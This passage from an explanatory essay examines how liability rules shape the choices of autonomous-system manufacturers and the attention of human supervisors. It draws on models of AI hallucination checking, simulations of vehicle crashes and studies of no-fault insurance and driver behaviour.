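| Low | 60% of situations | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% of situations | 39 | 7 | 1 |

The more autonomous system is better for society, but the manufacturer chooses it only when liable. A liable manufacturer could earn a profit of 2 by raising the price and selling only to the 75% of users who understand the risk. The other 25% would go without a system that would have reduced harm. Manufacturer liability can therefore improve a product but reduce the number of people who buy it.

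In an extension of the model, users can choose to be more attentive, and they do when they bear more of the liability. This effect shrinks as the system becomes more autonomous. Suppose a driver's attention prevents $100,000 of harm whenever it is needed, and the driver bears 67% of the loss. Attention is then worth $67 a trip to the driver if it is needed on one trip in 1,000, but only 67 cents if it is needed on one trip in 100,000.

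The best liability rule may change as the technology improves. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model professionals who can check an AI's output before acting on it. They find that making the professional liable is worthwhile only if it leads the professional to check. Once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary, liability should move to the developer. Before that point, improving the technology can backfire by discouraging checks that are still worth making.

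### Drivers may take less care as cars improve

Better automation could also make other people on the road less careful. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) simulates roads shared by human drivers and fully automated cars. In the simulation, as the automated share grew to about 70%, manufacturers made their cars safer, and human drivers took less care when they met an automated car. Total crashes still fell, because the improvement in the cars outweighed the drivers' reduced care.

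Making sensors cheaper had the same two effects. Giving automated cars their own lanes made the total crash rate higher than on shared roads until these cars made up about 60% of traffic. Manufacturers no longer had to protect against crashes with human drivers, so they chose a lower level of safety.

*Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (2026) gives a simple model of cars that warn one another about crashes, which suggests why drivers might respond like this. A careful driver regrets the effort if no accident happens, which counts as a loss of 1, while a reckless driver loses r if one does. A driver who receives no warning is careful only if the probability of an accident is above 1 ÷ (1 + r), which is 1% if r is 99. Making the road safer can push the probability below this threshold, and the driver then stops being careful.

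Di and colleagues chose some parameters to give the model a stable solution and deliberately left out partly automated cars. Their simulation shows that drivers could offset some of the benefit of safer cars, but it is poor evidence of how much they would, or of how a Level 2 driver would behave.

### Evidence on actual behaviour

All these models assume that people weigh the cost of care against what they expect to pay, but real supervisors vary more than that. Obidzinski and Oytana cite field research in which child-protection workers showed no significant automation bias, and other work in which radiologists underused an AI's predictions. A rule designed to correct excessive trust in machines could make things worse when supervisors already trust them too little.

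*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes that drivers tend to pay less attention even with basic assistance systems, but this does not show that greater liability would make them more attentive. It is also unclear how much liability contributed to the changes that Uber and Tesla made after their crashes, because both companies faced investigations and bad publicity as well.

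More direct evidence comes from ordinary driving. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that no-fault insurance laws, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths by about 6%. That suggests liability influences drivers, but the finding may not apply to supervisors. The drivers in the study were steering for themselves and could choose to slow down or stay sober, whereas a supervisor's mind can wander unintentionally. Researchers could test the effect on supervisors by comparing eye-tracking data from the same model of car in states with different fault rules, if manufacturers agreed to share it.
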